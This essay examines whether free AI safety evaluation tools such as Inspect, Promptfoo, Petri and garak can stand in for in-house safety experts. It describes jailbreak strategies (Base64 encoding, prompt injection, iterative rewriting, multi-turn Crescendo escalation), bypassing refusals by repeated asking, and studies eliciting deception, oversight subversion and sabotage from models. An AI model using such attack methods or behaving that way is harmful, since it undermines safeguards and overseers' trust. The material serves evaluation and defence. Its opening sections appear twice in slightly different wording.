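# Whether Public Evaluation Tools Can Replace In-House AI Safety Expertise

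## The free testing tools and the claim made for them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, with a rule for scoring the result. Developers run evaluations before a release to learn, for example, whether a model would help a novice attack a computer network or would deceive its user. The leading laboratories employ specialists for this work, but many other developers have none. Governments, nonprofits and companies publish free evaluation frameworks, which are programs that run, record and score evaluations. Some people hope that a developer without safety staff can use such a framework to test its own models adequately. That would make it much less important to have in-house expertise, meaning employees who can design, run, interpret and act on safety tests.

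### The parts of an evaluation

The documentation for *Inspect*, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows the usual structure of an evaluation. AISI is a British government body that tests advanced models. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, code that gets the model's answer to each task, and a grader that determines whether the answer counts as a success. Inspect saves everything in a log.

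One of Inspect's tutorials uses about twenty lines of code to test how well a model gives cybersecurity advice. One question is how to store passwords securely in a database, and the target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt (methods that scramble a password so that a thief cannot easily recover it). The framework sends the question to the model. A plain text comparison would fail because a correct reply could be worded in many ways, so a language model compares the reply with the target and marks it right or wrong. Inspect then logs the scores and full transcripts of what the tested model wrote and did.

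The tutorial also has a misleading default, which is that the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names a different grader. A user who knows the weaknesses of model grading will change this setting, as the tutorial's sample command does, but one who doesn't may keep it and still get a score.

Harder evaluations let the model act. In Inspect's "capture the flag" example, the model must find a hidden string on a practice computer by running commands. It needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and it works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems. The grader only checks whether the string appears in the submitted answer. A model that fails within the example's limits of three attempts and thirty messages might succeed with higher limits or a better prompt. Elicitation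 is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test performance and what it would achieve with better elicitation.

### The main tools and their keepers

- Inspect is a general-purpose framework for building and running evaluations. AISI released it in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation.
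- Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. It opened with dozens, as Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, reported, and now has more than 200. AISI founded it with the nonprofits Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Its current maintainer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) package page, is Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, although the page still lists AISI as author.
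- Promptfoo tests applications that companies build on language models. It also red-teams them, which means trying to make them misbehave. It belongs to OpenAI and remains open source.
- NVIDIA's *garak* is a vulnerability scanner that tries known attacks on a model or chatbot. NVIDIA and outside volunteers update it.
- EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) runs more than 60 academic benchmarks, most of them measures of general ability. EleutherAI, a research group, still maintains it.
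- Petri looks for bad conduct such as deception or flattery. One model, the auditor, acts out scenarios with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has since handed it to Meridian Labs.
- Bloom takes a plain description of one behaviour and writes the test scenarios and the scoring scale itself. Anthropic built the original, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is the version that runs on Petri, with more than 20 behaviours included.

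Several of these tools have changed hands recently, and the new owner matters to anyone relying on the results. Anthropic gave Petri away so that other companies would see its findings as neutral. OpenAI (2026), by contrast, announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, so a leading laboratory now owns a tool that people use to test its models. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting many model providers.

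Free tools can also stop working over time. HELM, a framework from Stanford University, stopped receiving new features and evaluations on 1 June 2026. Volunteers still fix what they can, but HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that parts may break as outside services change and advises users to check that each test still works. A developer without specialists may not notice when a test has stopped working. It also cannot assume that a public body has checked the tool. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes an entry for *Inspect*, but the entry carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet what it lists.

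### Who would depend on them

The question is most pressing for non-frontier developers, meaning organisations that train or adapt capable models but are not among the few leading laboratories. They include research consortia that train a model from scratch and companies that adapt someone else's. Many work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Some developers that use free testing tools also have their own safety staff. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a testing process for Apertus, a fully open multilingual model family, in which free benchmarks were one of three stages. The team trained the model to behave safely in ordinary use and ran public benchmarks on each release candidate, including HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. People had to evaluate each candidate by hand before it could be released. The team also gave outside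 testers access to copies with the refusals removed, to measure what the model could do as well as what it declined to do.

Other developers publish far less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight models released in 2025. Six mentioned filtering the training data for safety, some in one to three sentences, and hardly any reported testing what happens when a user tampers with the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reached a similar verdict on the leading open-weight developers, and noted that Meta reported evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without giving methods or results. A developer may test without publishing, but outsiders cannot distinguish that from not testing.

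Weak testing by these developers matters more as their models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Those models are old by now, but the release decision works the same way. A company that finds a fault in a hosted model can change or withdraw it. A developer can't do either to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is its last chance to act on the results. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in an independent tracker's comparison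 of leading models acting as autonomous agents.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), however, proposes matching the testing effort to a model's distance from the closed-source frontier, with simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well below it. A free tool might then be enough for a large share of small developers. But they would need some knowledge of testing to establish how far behind their model is, and to test it again, as the framework asks, whenever the training data, the model's tools or the form of release changes materially.

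### The case for relying on the tools

The argument for replacing in-house expertise with public tools starts from a shortage of that expertise. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) states that most AI development teams lack dedicated safety expertise and that many organisations may have none at all, and concludes that tools must work for people without it. A team that starts from nothing also faces a lot of engineering work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes the machinery behind serious evaluation as "rarely documented, and developed from scratch by every team" that attempts it.

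Free tools spread the cost of that work and pass on expert knowledge. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. A five-person company that installs Petri gets the same auditor and scoring scales. When Anthropic first published the tool, it reported running 111 starting instructions against 14 leading models and drawing out deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with misuse. The same generic instructions thus exposed faults in many models, several from other companies. This is the best evidence here that a test can be useful without being tailored, though Anthropic's own researchers ran the tests and read the results.

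Security tools transfer expertise even more directly. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a free scanner, built on garak, with 179 attack tests. Mozilla is adding attacks that outside researchers found for bounties, so users can run attacks they could never have invented. Mozilla says it published the scanner because AI moves too fast for any one team to solve the problem. It also offers free security assessments to organisations without a red team.

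A supporter of the tools can also say that, without them, such a developer would realistically do no testing at all. I find this hard to dismiss, and it means that a tool can be worth having without matching an expert team. But a tool that is better than nothing may still be inadequate. AISI itself claims only that sharing its methods "lowers the barrier" for others who want to build evaluation capability, which assumes that they plan to build some.

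## The free testing tools and the claim made for them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test, with a scoring rule, of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations before a release to learn, for example, whether a model would help a novice attack a computer network or would deceive its user. The leading laboratories employ specialists for this work, but many other developers have none. Governments, nonprofits and companies now publish free evaluation frameworks, which are programs that run, record and score evaluations. Some people hope that a developer without safety staff can download a framework and test its own models adequately. If so, in-house expertise (staff who can design, run, interpret and act on safety tests) would matter much less.

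### The parts of an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a free evaluation framework called *Inspect*. Its documentation describes an evaluation with the usual parts: a set of tasks, code that gets the model's answer to each task, and a grader that decides whether the answer counts as a success. The framework saves everything in a log.

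One of Inspect's tutorials uses about twenty lines of code to test how well a model gives cybersecurity advice. The framework sends the model a question about how to store passwords securely in a database. The target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt (methods that scramble a password so that a thief cannot easily recover it). A correct reply could be worded in many ways, so a plain text comparison would fail. Instead, a language model acts as grader, comparing the reply with the target and marking it right or wrong. The log records the scores and full transcripts of what the model wrote and did.

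By default, the model under test grades its own answers. Users who know the weaknesses of model grading will name a different grader, as the tutorial's sample command does, but those unaware of them will still get a score from the default setting.

Harder evaluations let the model act. In Inspect's "capture the flag" example, the model must find a hidden string on a practice computer by running commands. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems. The grader only checks whether the submitted answer contains the string. The example allows three attempts and thirty messages. A model that fails within those limits might succeed with more generous ones or a better prompt. Finding out is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as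 well as it can through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test shows and the performance better elicitation would show.

### The main tools and their keepers

- Inspect is a general-purpose framework for building and running evaluations. AISI released it in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation.
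- Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. It had dozens at its launch, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, and now has more than 200. AISI started it with two other organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The current maintainer, according to the package page of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026), is Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, although the page still lists AISI as author.
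- Promptfoo tests applications that companies build on language models. It also red-teams them, which means trying to make them misbehave. It belongs to OpenAI and remains open source.
- NVIDIA's *garak* is a vulnerability scanner that tries out attacks on a model or chatbot. NVIDIA and outside volunteers update it.
- EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) runs more than 60 academic benchmarks, many of them measures of general ability. EleutherAI, a research group, still maintains it.
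- Petri looks for bad conduct such as deception or flattery. One model, the auditor, acts out scenarios with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has since handed it to Meridian Labs.
- Bloom takes a plain description of one behaviour and writes the test scenarios and the scoring scale itself. Anthropic released the original, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is the version that runs on Petri, with more than 20 behaviours included.

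Several of these tools have changed hands recently, and the new owner matters to anyone relying on the results. Anthropic gave Petri away so that others would see the tool's findings as neutral. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, which would give a leading laboratory ownership of a tool that people use to test its models. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting many model providers.

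Free tools also need upkeep. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how volunteers in five-week cohorts wrote some of the tests in Inspect Evals. The project now takes code only from pre-approved contributors. HELM, a framework from Stanford University, stopped gaining features on 1 June 2026. Its *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that parts may break as outside services change and advises users to check that each test still works. A developer without specialists may not notice when a test has stopped working. The developer also cannot assume that a public body has checked the tools. The OECD's *Inspect* entry, in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, states that the OECD does not vet what it lists.

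### Who would depend on them

The developers in question are non-frontier, meaning they train or adapt capable models but are not among the few leading laboratories. Many of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a testing process in which free benchmarks were one stage of several. The team behind Apertus, a fully open multilingual model family, trained the model to behave safely in ordinary use, then ran public benchmarks on each release candidate, including HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. People had to evaluate each candidate by hand before it could be released. The team also made copies with the refusals removed and gave outside testers access to them, to measure what the model could do as well as what it refused to do.

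Other developers publish far less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025. Six mentioned curating the training data for safety, some in one to three sentences. The documentation largely omitted how well the models resisted tampering. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) came to a similar conclusion, and noted that Meta reported evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without giving methods or results. Some developers may run tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot tell which ones do.

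Weak testing by these developers matters more as their models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological risk, and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Those models are old by now, but the decision to release weights is still the same. A developer can alter or withdraw a faulty model that it hosts, but not copies that people have already downloaded. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in an independent tracker's comparison of leading models acting as autonomous agents.

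Some small developers need less testing than a laboratory does, though. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes matching the effort to a model's distance from the closed-source frontier, with simplified evaluation for models well below it. On that view, a free tool might be enough for a large share of small developers. They would still need some knowledge of testing, because they would first have to establish how far behind their model is, and then test again whenever its training data, tools or form of release changed materially.

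### The case for relying on the tools

The argument that public tools can replace in-house safety expertise starts from a shortage of that expertise. Most AI development teams lack dedicated safety expertise, according to *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), which calls for tools that people without it can use. A team that starts from nothing also has a lot of engineering work to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes much of the work behind serious evaluation as "rarely documented, and developed from scratch by every team" that attempts it.

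Free tools spread that cost and pass on expert knowledge. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. A company of five people that installs Petri gets the same auditor design and scoring scales. When Anthropic first published Petri, it reported running 111 starting instructions against 14 leading models and eliciting deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with misuse. One generic set of instructions exposed faults in many models, which is good evidence that a test need not be tailored to one model to be useful, though Anthropic's own researchers ran the tests and read the results.

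Security tools transfer expertise even more directly. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a free scanner, built on garak, with 179 attack tests and six more from a programme that pays outside researchers for new attacks. Users can run these attacks even if they could never have invented them. Mozilla says it published the scanner because AI moves too fast for any single team to solve the problem alone. Mozilla also offers free security assessments to organisations without a red team.

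A supporter of the tools can add, plausibly, that such a developer would often do no testing without them, so a tool can be worth having even if it doesn't match an expert team. But a tool can be better than no testing and still be inadequate. AISI itself claims only that sharing its methods makes it easier for others to build an evaluation capability, which assumes that they intend to build one.

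### The case against

The most detailed objections come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also gives Inspect away. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) argues that a test result means little without a threat model, an account of who or what could cause which harm with a model, and by what steps. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them. If it is cyberattack, one poor score shows little, because AISI found that the same model could do well in one area of hacking and badly in another. Nobody can make these choices in advance for every model and every use.

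Elicitation raises a similar difficulty. AISI, which was one of the largest evaluation teams in the world, wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much from a model as a motivated person could. A developer that runs a ready-made test once, on default settings, knows less about what such a person could get. AISI advised against making strong claims based on automated testing alone.

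Then someone has to read the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transect* (2026), a post announcing a free program for reading transcripts, explains that reconstructing what happened in a long test can take significant time and subject-matter expertise, and that language models' judgements of transcripts "can be wrong or misleading". The October 2026 post repeats the institute's earlier warning on this point, even though models and tools have improved a great deal since 2024. Finally, the developer has to act on the results. It needs thresholds, which are results fixed in advance at which it must take a stated step, such as delaying a release or adding a safeguard (a measure that reduces harm, like a filter or an access limit). A framework can report that a score has crossed a threshold, but someone with authority over the release has to set the threshold and enforce it.

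Even people who build public tests seem to share some of these doubts. The safety-benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations.

The disagreement is largely about how similar the dangers are from one model to the next. Experts can design a test once for dangers that models share, and everyone can reuse it, but someone has to examine each model individually for dangers that depend on its languages, tools, users or release method.

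### Three meanings of "substitute"

A free tool is a substitute for safety staff if it does their job without them, and a complement if it makes them more useful. People who say that free tools could replace safety staff may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The boldest claim made for the free testing tools is that they can replace in-house safety experts. To support this claim, researchers would need to give the same model to a team with a tool but no specialists and to an expert team, then compare the problems they found and the release decisions they reached. The dangers that only the experts caught would matter most. Showing that the tool finds some faults would not be enough, because a developer also has to trust it when it finds none.

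A more modest claim is that the tool handles routine testing, so a developer needs fewer experts. AISI's 2024 testing plan divides the work this way, starting with automated tests that take a few days. Only worrying or surprising results lead to manual elicitation and attempts by specialists to break the model, which can take weeks. This reduces the need for experts only if the quick tests rarely miss a dangerous model, and AISI called it an open question how far they could replace the slower ones. Evidence for the claim would come from running both kinds of test on the same models and counting what the quick tests miss, and from developers that reached the same findings with fewer specialist hours.

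The last possibility is that the tool makes experts more productive and does little without them. Teams with specialists would then gain a lot from a new framework, while teams without them would install it, collect scores and release much the same models as before. Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) fits this pattern, since a specialist evaluation group gave up its own framework for Inspect, but it also fits the claim about routine work. Uptake figures are even weaker evidence. Webster and D'Angelo count more than 350,000 developers who have used Promptfoo, and that number would look the same whether the tool replaced expertise, stretched it or left it as necessary as before. Telling the three apart would require evidence of what those developers caught or missed. Ordinary software security, where small teams have long had free scanners, has a longer record of that kind.

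## Choosing which harms to test for

Before running a safety test, someone has to decide which harms it should look for. A free framework comes with ready-made tests, and a developer without safety staff may simply run them all. Specialists usually start from a threat model instead, then choose or write tests for the steps towards harm where the AI model could make a difference.

### Building a threat model

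In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, describe a six-step method adapted from risk analysis in industries such as nuclear power. The field is still young, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop paper, describes only two main approaches to modelling AI risks quantitatively, including this one.

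A simple fraud shows how the method works. A criminal emails an employee, pretends to be the chief executive and asks for an urgent payment.

1. Choose a scenario. The modellers combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Cyberattacks alone give about 560 combinations, many of them rare, implausible or nearly identical. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cut them to nine. One is close to this example: amateurs who use deception and fraudulent business email against organisations with money or valuable data.
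2. Break the scenario into factors. The yearly damage is the number of criminals, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss from each success. The chance of success splits into steps that must all go right. Here the criminal has to find out who handles payments, make that person believe the email, and get the money sent before anyone checks.
3. Estimate the baseline without AI, from historical rates, incident reports and expert review. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, cite a UK figure of more than £10,000 for the average loss in this kind of fraud. The other numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that 1,000 criminals make 50 attempts each, and that their chances at the three steps are 50%, 10% and 20%. Those chances multiply to 1%, so 50,000 attempts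 produce 500 successes and £5 million in losses.
4. Choose measurable indicators. A good one is a benchmark that current models have not yet mastered, that researchers respect, and that resembles a step in the attack. The SaferAI team examined two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two, one made of hacking-competition puzzles and the other of real software flaws. It found nothing suitable for social engineering, which is the central step in this fraud, and used the hacking scores as a rough stand-in.
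5. Ask experts how AI changes each factor. They answer questions of this form: if this were the hardest task a model could do, how likely would the criminal be to succeed at this step? Each expert gives a best guess and a range, hears the others' reasons and then revises. In the example, they might conclude that AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance that the employee believes the email from 10% to 15%.
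6. Combine the estimates. Losses in the example rise from £5 million to £15 million a year. The real method uses the experts' ranges instead of single numbers and samples from them repeatedly, so the result is a spread of possible losses with a probability for each.

The exercise shows a developer what to test. In the example, the extra attempts add more to the losses than the better emails do. A test that only checks whether the model will write a fraudulent email would miss the larger effect.

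Murray and colleagues estimate that with this method, a single risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of knowledge. Only one of the nine cyber scenarios got a full panel of human experts. To scale the method, the team also had language models play the part of experts, and one human checked their estimates for implausible values. The simulated experts produced lower risk totals than the human experts, and the difference grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

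In a small experiment, the team sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He disputed all three. This is weak evidence because it comes from one reviewer, but it suggests that an expert can catch false figures that a developer without one would have no obvious reason to question.

A small developer may not need all six steps. Murray and colleagues argue that choosing scenarios and breaking them into steps is useful even before anyone assigns numbers. A few people who know both the product and the crime could probably do that on paper in a few days.

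### From a threat model to test questions

Mai and colleagues at AISI used a threat model of this simpler kind to write fraud tests covering romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. They drew on UK law and past incidents to identify six stages at which a criminal might want help: planning, gathering information about targets, faking identities or documents, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and scaling up.

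For each stage, they wrote an opening request and a follow-up, with separate versions for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with technical skills, and an organised group. They worded each request in two ways, one openly criminal and one innocent-sounding, such as research for a security presentation. This produced 216 prompts. Police and policy officials checked that the scenarios were realistic.

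The team put the prompts to 14 models and used Inspect to have a language model grade the answers on a six-point scale. For how much usable material they gave a criminal, 88.5% of answers got one of the two lowest grades, meaning a refusal or generic information. Making requests sound innocent raised the average score by 0.86 points. In the identity theft scenario, models refused almost every openly criminal request but gave noticeably more help when the same request sounded like security research. A test that used only blunt requests would have overstated the models' safety.

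Some of the expert detail made little difference, though. Scores hardly changed with the type of criminal, and a free tool can reword requests on any topic to sound innocent. Both points favour generic tools. But the type of scam did change the results, and the team needed people who knew the crimes to choose the scams and the stages.

That dependence on experts limited the test to three scams, because each scam needed its own validation. A small developer can download the scoring software, but for security reasons the team shares the prompts and detailed scoring rules only with verified researchers.

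### Moonshot's test of Kimi K2

A developer can also skip the threat model and use a tool's menu as its list of harms. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in its published safety test of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model. The safety section of *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report, contains no threat model, and the team chose its harms from Promptfoo's menu.

Promptfoo has "plugins", each of which writes hostile prompts about one kind of harm. The team used 47 of them in five groups:

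- Harmful (9 plugins), including hate speech, self-harm and graphic content.
- Criminal (11), ranging from chemical and biological weapons and child exploitation to cybercrime and copyright violation.
- Misinformation (11), including made-up facts, political opinions, endorsing a competitor, and agreeing to contracts without supervision.
- Privacy (5), covering different ways of leaking personal data.
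- Security (11), including malicious code, attempts to extract the model's hidden instructions, and the public HarmBench collection.

Promptfoo also has "strategies", which determine how it sends a request to the model. The basic strategy sends the request as written. Base64 converts it into a code that computers use to transmit data. Prompt injection adds text meant to override the model's instructions. The iterative jailbreak keeps rewriting the request to get past a refusal, and Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns.

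The team generated three prompts for each pairing of plugin and strategy, or six where the pairing worked in both English and Chinese. People then reviewed the answers in several rounds, with the same reviewer judging every case in a given test set to keep the judgments consistent. These were Kimi K2's pass rates, in per cent:

| Plugin group | Basic | Base64 | Prompt injection | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
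|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 64.7 |
| Criminal | 100 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Privacy | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Security | 77.8 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

Kimi K2 passed every basic prompt in the Criminal group but failed more than four in ten of the harder ones. A team with no safety specialists could have learned this quickly from Promptfoo.

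Moonshot's team notes that human review is somewhat subjective, and that elaborate attacks do not always beat simple ones, because a prompt can lose its meaning after several rounds of rewriting. A model may then pass only because the question no longer makes sense. The team also notes that some plugins test for misuse of external tools, which has limited relevance to a language model without tools.

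That last point is odd for Kimi K2, because Moonshot built and promoted it as a model for agents that use tools. To build a threat model, the team would have started from tool use and considered what harm K2 could do with access to a browser, a company's files or a payment system. Choosing from the menu led them to focus on what a chatbot might say instead.

The menu also gives every plugin the same weight. Chemical and biological weapons are one of eleven plugins in the Criminal group, and copyright violations are another. Kimi K2 failed 44% of Criminal prompts under Crescendo, but the results table shows only group averages, so a reader cannot tell whether those failures involved copyright or weapons. Other plugins, such as the one for endorsing a competitor, matter for a customer-service chatbot but hardly at all for the public release of a model's weights.

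### How much a few prompts can show

The results table gives percentages but not the number of prompts. The Criminal pass rates under the four attack strategies are consistent with 66 prompts per strategy, or six for each of 11 plugins. For instance, 37 passes out of 66 gives the reported 56.06%. The basic row is consistent with a larger set of 264. These totals are inferences from the percentages. If 66 is right, the 95% confidence interval around the 56% pass rate runs from about 44% to 67%.

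This is precise enough for a rough comparison between models. On the 66 Criminal prompts with the iterative jailbreak, Kimi K2 passed 57.6% and Qwen3 passed 53.0%. That is a difference of three answers and could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V3 passed 21.2%, which is a real difference.

Each plugin contributes at most six prompts per strategy, which is far too few to estimate the failure rate for any single harm precisely. Suppose the model passes all six prompts about biological weapons. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of six passes in a row is (1 − *f*)⁶, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 39%. At 95% confidence, six passes therefore cannot rule out a model that gives dangerous help more than a third of the time. To lower the limit from 39% to 1%, the developer would need about 300 prompts without a failure.

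Even these figures are optimistic. The formula treats the prompts as independent, but an English prompt and a Chinese one from the same plugin probably tend to succeed or fail together. It also assumes the prompts are a fair sample of what real attackers would ask, when they are a sample of what the tool generates. A developer can easily run ten times as many prompts from the same plugin and get a much narrower interval, but will still have learned nothing about harms that have no plugin.

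Developers can also collect dozens of public test sets and average the results. This covers more harms, but an average can hide a serious failure. If a developer gives 70 test sets equal weight, a model that fails one completely loses only about 1.4 percentage points. Public sets also aren't designed around what is unusual about a particular model. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an unrelated model with a similar name, which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built from scratch. Its multilingual training data concentrates on Arabic, and the team publishes the full training data and history so that others can keep training the model. A threat model for K2-V2 would therefore cover whether it refuses harmful requests as reliably in Arabic as in English, and what someone could turn it into with further training.

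### Tests written from a developer's own policy

Instead of using a fixed list of harms, some tools generate tests from the developer's description of what the model must not do. Bloom does this for a single behaviour. Aymara AI, from the company Aymara, does it for written safety policies. The developer describes its product and states a rule in plain language, and the tool generates adversarial prompts to test that rule. It marks each of the model's answers as a pass or a fail, with a short explanation.

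Policy-based tools are a good answer to the objection that nobody can choose the right harms in advance for every model. A company with no safety staff may still know its own users well. Someone who runs a tutoring service knows what children ask, and can use such a tool to turn that knowledge into a test without programming test cases.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* describes a trial of the method on 20 commercial models. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, works at Aymara, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that developers need such tools. He wrote ten policies, drawing on AI safety literature, the usage policies of large AI companies and regulations such as the EU AI Act, and the tool generated 25 prompts for each. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. They did well on misinformation, averaging 95.7%, and very badly on privacy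 and impersonation, averaging 24.3%.

The gap between those two topics is good evidence that a developer's choice of policies matters. A company that tested only for misinformation would have concluded that its model was nearly perfect. But the low score also depends on how Contreras worded the rule. His privacy policy forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person, so a harmless parody of a politician might count as a failure. Someone has to judge whether the problem is in the rule or the model.

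In the trial, the tool's standard inputs were enough for most of the ten policies. But for hate speech, copyright and sexual content, Contreras wrote example prompts by hand to steer the tool, and for sexual content he also added detailed instructions on what makes a strong adversarial prompt. He had designed the tool and knew that its first attempts were too weak. A developer without that experience might have accepted them and reported a better score.

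His rule on malicious use also has too few prompts, with only 25 to cover phishing, scams, fraud, manipulation and social engineering. Even if a model passed all 25, its true failure rate could still be about 11%. Mai and colleagues used 216 prompts for three scams alone.

A harder problem is that the tool only tests for harms the developer has thought to write down. Writing a good policy takes much of the expertise that, as Contreras notes, most development teams lack. His ten policies are a reasonable starting point, but a developer that copies them is again choosing from someone else's list of harms.

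### Borrowing threat models from the leading laboratories

A developer could instead copy the threat models of the leading laboratories. The argument for this is that other developers trail the leaders, so by the time a smaller developer's model can do something dangerous, a leading laboratory's model has already done it. That laboratory's specialists and government testers will have identified the threat and published something about it, so the smaller developer would need to read their work but not repeat it.

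There is fairly good evidence of such a lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer exercises in simulated company networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure of four to eight months for general ability, based on outside data.

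A developer close behind the leaders gets some warning, and one further behind gets more. Four months is enough time to build a few risk models at SaferAI's pace if the developer can find the experts, but it is little time to find them from scratch.

The lag is not fixed, though. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The institute warned that its result does not predict when open models will match them. AISI and its US counterpart later jointly tested Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Its safeguards did not block requests for help with hacking. AISI also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities,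 since its comparison covers only hacking.

The safety frameworks that laboratories publish may also be less useful than they sound. Murray and colleagues criticise these frameworks for defining dangerous levels of ability but leaving out much of the path to harm, such as how attackers behave and whom they target. A developer that copies them gets a list of worrying abilities but little guidance on which test questions to ask.

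Fraud raises a more basic difficulty, because the danger does not depend much on a model's ability. Mai and colleagues found no clear pattern of larger or newer models giving criminals more help. With innocent-sounding requests, the most useful model for producing fraud material was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with only eight billion parameters, retrained to remove its refusals. It averaged 3.26 on the six-point scale, against 1.45 for Anthropic's much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. A score of three means a draft that still needs work, so the help was modest. But a small developer cannot assume its model is too weak to help a fraudster just because it is years behind the leading models.

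### What changes when the weights are public

A laboratory that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, filter requests and ban users, and can account for these protections in its threat models. A developer that releases weights cannot apply these protections to downloaded copies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works on ordinary users, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

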